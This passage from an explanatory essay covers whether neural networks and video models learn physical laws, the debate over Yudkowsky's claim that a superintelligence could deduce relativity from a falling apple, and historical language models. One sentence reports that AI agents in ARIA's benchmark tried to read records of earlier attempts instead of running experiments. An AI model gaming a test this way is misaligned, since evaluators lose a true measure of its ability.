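The first was how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins have no more in common than distant ones, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original transformer had learned only a rough map, in which points on a circular orbit appeared in its internal numbers as four blurred clusters. A network that can't represent distance accurately will have trouble with a force that depends on distance.

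Using fewer bins gave a better map, and using the coordinates themselves removed the need to learn one. But using coordinates also caused small errors to build up when the network predicted many steps ahead from its own output, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with errors. With the right amount of noise, the network that used coordinates predicted better than the one that used bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

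Even then, the network appeared to fit an ellipse to up to 100 past positions and continue along it, like Kepler, rather than use Newton's method. A simple probe of the network's internal numbers recovered the ellipse's size and shape almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9.

The third change was to let the network see only the last two positions. The results then reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's laws suggest why. If r(t) is the planet's position as seen from the sun and Δ is a short time step, then

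r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ²·GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. The rule for the frictionless spring has the same form, because 1.618x(t) is 2x(t) minus 0.382x(t), and the second part is the spring's pull. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by its shape alone, so the network has to calculate the pull in some form to predict accurately.

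This worked partly because every simulated planet orbited the same sun, with GM equal to 1. If the suns had different masses, as in the earlier experiment, the network would need at least three positions to estimate the pull, just as it would with springs of unknown mass.

The network that used ellipses also made better long-range predictions than the one that used forces. Two noisy positions give a poor estimate of a planet's velocity, whereas errors in a hundred positions partly cancel out. Someone who chose between the networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that uses less of Newton's theory. That would be a mistake only if conditions changed. For example, if a spacecraft in the same orbit fired its engine, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would no longer predict its path, though the law of gravity would still apply.

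Liu and colleagues describe their changes as minimal assumptions that don't build in the physics, which is fair for the first two. But they chose a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. A researcher with an unfamiliar system would have to try different lengths without knowing which result to trust. They also looked for the force only with a probe, so it is unclear whether the network could use it for another task. They acknowledge that a person has to know what to look for, and that the network never outputs an equation. A natural next step would be to train the two-position network to predict forces, as in the earlier experiment, and see whether its predictions follow Newton's law on new orbits.

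### A hanging lamp in an earthquake

In both orbit experiments, nothing disturbed the planets' motion. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what video models do when something disturbs the motion. An earthquake shakes a ceiling, and a lamp on a rigid rod swings below it. The model must produce a 12-second video from a picture of the lamp and the movement of the ceiling.

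The researchers further trained six existing video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a pendulum. Before this, none of the models could produce a normal swing. The training score depended only on similarity to these videos and included no law of mechanics. The equation of a pendulum still influenced the training indirectly, because the simulation used it to generate the motion in the videos.

Li and colleagues then measured the generated motion for three effects, each harder to learn than the last.

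- Resonance. The lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at close to the lamp's natural frequency. All six models reproduced this.
- The arc. Because the rod is rigid, the lamp must rise as it swings outwards. On a one-metre rod, a lamp 30 centimetres to one side is about 4.6 centimetres higher. Five models kept close to the arc.
- Softening. A wide swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one. For an initial angle θ in radians, the period is roughly T·(1 + θ²/16), where T is the period of a very small swing. A swing from 60 degrees takes about 7 per cent longer than one from 10 degrees. Five models reproduced this when they first saw two seconds of the lamp swinging.

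Softening accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the lamp's squared movement in the training videos, mostly in the few clips with very wide swings. A model that ignored it would have lost very little accuracy, so it is striking that five models learned it.

Li and colleagues replaced the two-second clip the models saw with one in which the lamp ended in the same position but swung at the wrong period, the one it would have without softening. The models still produced most of the correct softening, so they had not simply copied the period from the clip. Zhang and Gilpin's copying program would fail this kind of test. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through, the best five models followed the change in at least 53 of 63 cases.

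The models also worked beyond their training data. When the rods were shorter or longer than any in training, the swings produced by Wan, the most accurate model, implied lengths within about 6 per cent of the correct ones. When two or three objects hung from the ceiling, each swung at its own period, although the training videos had shown only one object. Wan also animated a photograph of a real lamp with the right timing.

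Each model also received the length of the rod as a number, but it took the timing from the picture instead. When the number was wrong, Wan's average error was about 39 millimetres, while the pendulum equation, which depends on the number, was off by at least 175 millimetres. The equation was more accurate when the number was right, with an error of 11.5 millimetres against Wan's 18.7. Not using the number protected Wan from errors in it, but it also means that nobody could change the number to get Wan's prediction for a longer rod.

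### When the lamp does not swing

The models did much worse when given a single picture of a lamp held at a wide angle. Only Wan produced the right softening, and only in three of four sets of runs. In another model, Hunyuan, the lamp stayed still at 60 degrees, although Hunyuan had passed all three tests when given two seconds of motion. A single picture doesn't show the lamp's velocity. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce a law and still fail because it has the wrong starting state. A test that used only single pictures would not have shown what Hunyuan had learned.

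Errors also built up over the 12 seconds, because the models generated the video in two-second pieces and each piece carried over errors from the one before. From the second piece onward, replacing a model's own previous frames with correct ones removed 61 to 76 per cent of the error in the lamp's horizontal position. Changing how often the model started a new piece changed how fast the swing died away, much as the choice of time step affects a conventional simulator.

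In a further test, one version of Wan learned to generate videos of lamps, double pendulums and a block rocking on the floor. It reproduced many features of all three, but not the block's impacts. A rocking block suddenly loses speed when it hits the floor, and in the generated videos this loss was only 31 per cent of the correct amount. The model may have learned softening but not impacts because softening affects every swing, whereas an impact is over almost at once.

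Accuracy was a poor guide to which laws a model had learned. Two networks trained from scratch on the same videos had about half of Wan's error on familiar kinds of scene, and they reproduced softening after seeing two seconds of motion. But when three objects hung from the ceiling, both networks merged them into one object in the middle, where the lamp had always been in training. Removing a small part of the version of Wan that had learned all three systems raised its error for the lamp 4.5-fold, yet it still reproduced resonance, the arc and softening.

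These results look more favourable than those for the planets, but the two groups tested different abilities. Li and colleagues had the models generate motion, as they were trained to do, in new conditions. Vafa and colleagues asked for a different quantity, the force. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, much as a person may catch a ball reliably without being able to calculate its acceleration.

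Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever form it takes inside the model. By that standard, five of the models learned a good deal of pendulum mechanics. A theory in the sense used here would also have to cover changes absent from the training videos. Every lamp in those videos swung under the same gravity, so the videos could not show how gravity affects the period. Anyone with the pendulum equation can calculate that the same lamp would take about two and a half times as long to swing on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong.

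## Could a far more capable system exploit physics unknown to science?

Some people think a much more intelligent system could fill the gaps in its training data by working out the laws of physics from very few observations. Others expect a powerful optimiser to find effects that no scientist has described, whether or not it has a theory of them. These claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

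### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made the first claim in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that gives people on Earth one bit a second. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid, and they have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. From small differences within and between the grids, they work out that each is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and find laws for how the objects move. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently.

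Yudkowsky then claims that, in the real world, a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He adds that it might still prefer Newton's theory and only be considering Einstein's. He thinks one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

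Yudkowsky's superintelligence would do almost the opposite of theory-free learning, because it would infer an excellent theory from three pictures. Thompson's chip took 250,000 trials to evolve, and the process produced no theory.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for the efficient use of data is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It starts with every computer program that could have generated the observations. A program L bits long gets a weight of

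2^(−L)

so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data, and the remaining programs predict what comes next in proportion to their weights.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 100 bits long and the other 110, and they disagree about the next bit. The shorter has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so the method gives that program's prediction a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the shorter program immediately.

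Yudkowsky says that one new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, which limits how fast a system can learn from data. Even within that limit, 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a small uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits. But most of those bits repeat what neighbouring pixels already show, and bits unrelated to gravity reveal nothing about it, however many there are.

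No machine can carry out the full method, because there is no general way to find out whether a program will ever produce its next output. Yudkowsky uses it only as an upper bound on what a mind could learn from data.

The method also shows what the apple can and can't contribute. After any amount of data, the odds of general relativity against Newton's theory are

2^(−(L_E − L_N)) × P(data | Einstein) / P(data | Newton)

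where L_E and L_N are the lengths of the two theories as programs. If both theories fit the video equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the odds never change. If Einstein's theory takes 20 more bits to write, the odds against it are about a million to one before the first frame and the same after the thousandth. In one sense the ideal method has general relativity under consideration before it sees any apple, since it considers every computable theory. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore only interesting if the frames make the theory likely enough to be worth acting on.

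### What the frames leave open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The physicist takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but it is the version that would matter in practice, because random typing could also produce Einstein's equations without showing that they are likely to be true.

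The first few frames do provide a lot of information. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge, and some markings disappear on one side as others appear on the opposite side. A solid object in three dimensions explains this well. A third frame makes it possible to estimate acceleration from the apple's positions:

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δ²

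At 30 frames a second, Δ is a thirtieth of a second, and gravity makes the numerator about 11 millimetres. If a pixel covers 1 millimetre and each position may be off by up to half a pixel, the result may be off by up to 18 per cent. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame.

Later frames add less and less, because by the twentieth the system will have fairly strong evidence that the apple accelerates steadily downwards. But Newton's law is a much broader claim, that all masses attract one another with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. titotal lists simpler explanations that fit the video equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might naturally accelerate, or the camera might be on a spaceship with its engine running.

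Two falling apples even look like evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives each an acceleration towards the other of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (The figure in titotal's post is ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. Explaining the fall by attraction between masses would require assuming an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres below the picture.

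The webcam also could not show how gravity changes with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

The evidence that distinguished Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's came from astronomical measurements, which a video of an apple would not contain. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that Einstein's theory gave this number without any adjustment, but that astronomers had already known it for decades. The theory also made a new prediction, that starlight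 passing near the sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gave, and astronomers tested this during the 1919 eclipse.

The grass doesn't help much either. Its shape depends on its weight and stiffness, neither of which the picture shows. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both example pictures came from computer graphics programs whose code contained neither theory of gravity, so a system that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

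### Light, shadow and short equations

Readers who defended Yudkowsky replied that titotal had focused too much on the apple's movement and too little on the light. Shadows show where the light is coming from, and shading reveals the apple's round shape even in a single frame. A short program that traces light rays bouncing off a few simple shapes could reproduce much of the picture. An ideal learner would therefore quickly infer that space is three-dimensional, and titotal largely agrees in the post.

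A lens bends different colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes around edges. The defenders also suggest that a system might infer from these fringes that the camera's red, green and blue values measure the same kind of thing at different frequencies. They point out that the mix of colours in sunlight is roughly that of any very hot object, which physicists could not explain until they developed quantum theory. They add that a good theory of light might also lead to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, then to special relativity (Einstein's earlier theory, which does not include gravity), and finally to general relativity.

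The camera is the weak point in the defenders' route. For each pixel, it records three totals, one for the light that passed through each filter. A smooth spectrum and one made of a few sharp lines can give the same three totals, and the filters and the temperature of the source are unknown to the system. Sunlight also contains dark lines that reveal which atoms it has passed through, but a webcam adds them into the same totals. An instrument that spreads light into a full spectrum would make that route much more plausible.

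Another reply concerns simplicity. To someone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces, Einstein's equation is short:

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) · T_μν

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes curvature, and the right side describes matter and energy. Newton's theory is much easier to calculate with, but Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run. Newton's advantage in length may therefore be smaller than it seems, or nonexistent. However, the rule that things in this picture accelerate downwards at a constant rate is shorter than either theory and fits equally well.

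A complete program also has to reproduce the picture, including the camera, the lamp and the position of every leaf. That description would be far longer than the laws of physics. Deeper laws might shorten the description by explaining why apples are round and red, but a program with crude laws and a simple list of shapes might be shorter still. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

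Some defenders argue that the picture's existence is itself evidence about physical laws. Apples depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics, and even an animated apple needs an animator who lives in a universe with suitable laws. This might favour rich laws over crude ones, but the same argument would apply equally to a picture of a teapot, so the evidence would not come from the apple's fall.

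The three-frame claim looks wrong in titotal's version, but whether Yudkowsky's own version is wrong depends on what "consideration" means. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's broader point that people learn much less from data than they could. And titotal accepts that a real system would have far more information than a few frames provide.

### Could a webcam detect relativity?

With a longer video, the question is whether the apple's fall contains any visible sign of relativity. At the Earth's surface, the difference between Einstein's theory and Newton's is roughly

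GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

as a fraction of the effect of gravity, where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, that is 0.7 nanometres. A pixel that covers 1 millimetre is more than a million times as wide.

Averaging helps because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of frames. If software can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel in each frame, it needs about 20 billion frames to reduce the error to 0.7 nanometres. A one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, or about 13 frames, so that would take roughly 1.5 billion drops. Air resistance would hold the apple back by about 4 millimetres in each drop, and averaging can't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

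Even this estimate overstates the difference the system could detect. Most of the 0.7 nanometres comes from a very slightly different strength of gravity, which the system has to estimate from the same video. It would fit a value that was off by less than one part in a billion, and the Newtonian prediction would match again. Fitting would leave only the part of the difference that changes with the apple's height and speed, which is around 10⁻¹⁶ metres, smaller than a proton.

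Physicists can detect relativity over a height of one metre using the best atomic clocks. The higher clock runs faster by about one part in 10¹⁶. A more intelligent observer might think of building such a clock after seeing the apple fall, but could not get the clock's reading from the webcam.

### Rediscovering relativity from old books

A fairer test would give a system the several centuries of experiments and theories that Einstein had. In 2026 several groups trained language models only on old texts, which makes a version of this test possible.

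One reason to expect difficulty is theoretical. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that the idea of creativity as data compression does not explain general relativity, because Einstein had so little data to compress. For example, an astronomer could keep Newton's theory and add 43 arcseconds a century to the precession of Mercury's orbit by hand. Writing down that number to within 2 per cent takes about six bits, so explaining it saves only about six bits, far fewer than it would take to write down a new theory of gravity. Einstein's main reasons for seeking a new theory were that Newton's gravity acted instantly, which conflicted with special relativity, and that Newton's theory did not explain why all objects fall at the same rate.

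Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that generative AI can find patterns and is getting good at proofs but has no mechanism for inventing explanations. Solomonoff induction doesn't need one because it tries every possible program. A real system can't do that, so it needs a good way to choose which ideas to try.

GPT-1900 is the most direct attempt. Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model with 3.29 billion adjustable numbers, trained first on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text and then on physics texts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, the colours of hot objects and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later version scored higher.

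The score does not show that the model rediscovered relativity. The three examples point mainly to quantum and nuclear physics. The model also did not have to work out which observations mattered, because its trainers picked them out. And whoever designs the rewards already knows modern physics, so the rewards may steer the model towards the right answer even if no modern text does.

The model is weak in other ways too. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several historical models on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. The basic version of GPT-1900 scored 36.7 per cent on the easy questions and 23.9 per cent on the hard ones. Their own model, TypewriterLM, scored 43.3 and 27.9 per cent, while a smaller modern model scored 77.4 and 51.6. When a model gets most school science questions wrong, its failure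 to derive general relativity is weak evidence of what a stronger one could do.

TypewriterLM has a better cutoff for the purpose because its texts end in 1913, after special relativity and two years before Einstein completed general relativity. But Luo and colleagues built it mainly for research on history and language, and they trained it on only 54 billion tokens, of which 0.13 per cent came from a collection of Royal Society papers.

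A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge gets into old texts. Talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, is too late for a relativity test, but its developers found that it had learned about the Second World War and the United Nations. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a library may list the wrong date for a book, or a 1960 edition may add a new preface to a book from 1925. A single footnote about Einstein could spoil the test. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. They also required the answers used in later training to take their vocabulary from the old documents, but they don't claim to have removed every leak.

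Other researchers test modern models on invented physics, since no book contains the answer. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) has a model find the rules of an unfamiliar world, formulate them, make predictions and review the result. The British research agency ARIA (2026) lets AI agents experiment in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. ARIA's Albert Benchmark reports the best of three runs in each world, so it measures a model's best performance, not its reliability.

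Modern models are already helping to write new theories. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, hopes that AI can help explain time and gravity (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, developed with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions, including one critic's description of it as a publicity stunt. The proposal claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies, but any serious rival would have to do the same, so this can't show which theory is right. Science 2.0 argues that physicists already have several candidate theories and lack the experiments to choose between them.

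### Could an optimiser stumble on an unknown effect?

The second claim doesn't depend on the system being able to form theories. The argument that a search will exploit unmodelled effects applies equally to effects unknown to science. However, the usual evidence for that argument comes from evolved circuits, which used only known effects.

Yudkowsky has compared a superintelligence's inventions to an air conditioner built from plans sent back to the eleventh century. A craftsman could follow the plans and still be astonished by the cold air, because nobody at the time knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. So people can build a device without knowing the physics behind it, but the engineers who drew these plans did know it. The example supports the claim that a system with better science could surprise people, but not the claim that a search without any science would find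 the effect.

A search can find an unknown effect by accident only if the effect changes the search's score. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that new fundamental forces almost certainly make no difference to everyday objects. In quantum theory, if an unknown particle could push on ordinary atoms strongly enough to matter, collisions between ordinary particles should produce it, and decades of experiments would have revealed it. Any undiscovered forces must therefore be very weak or act only over tiny distances. This is a strong argument against a robot or a computer chip finding a new force by chance.

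The search must also be able to reach conditions in which the effect appears. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an apparatus to look for the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how they mounted it on a stone slab that floated on mercury. They found almost nothing. This was a major discovery to physicists with a theory that predicted the effect, and it helped prepare the way for special relativity. An optimiser might have missed the importance of the result, because an effect that fails to appear gives it no higher score to pursue.

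Time is the other limit. Suppose an effect improves a device's score by one part in a million, and each measurement varies at random by 1 per cent. To make the difference twice its standard error, a search needs about 800 million trials at each of two settings. At five seconds a trial, as on Thompson's chip, that would take 250 years. A thousand devices of the same design could do it in three months, if small differences between them didn't hide the effect. A more capable system could also design a more sensitive measurement, but it could not make a material age faster at room temperature or make the next eclipse come sooner.

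These objections are much weaker against a system that designs its own instruments, but such a system would be doing science rather than finding effects by chance. The dusty-plasma study found charges that physicists still can't explain, using an experiment that isolated the forces and a model that already contained Newton's second law.

Carroll's argument also leaves out an important kind of unknown. Physicists can know the laws that govern electrons and atomic nuclei and still fail to predict what a trillion trillion of them will do together. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than most physicists had thought possible. Researchers soon found related materials that do so at much higher temperatures, and they still don't agree on why. A system that could make and test thousands of new materials a day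 might well find regularities like this one and use them long before anybody could explain them.
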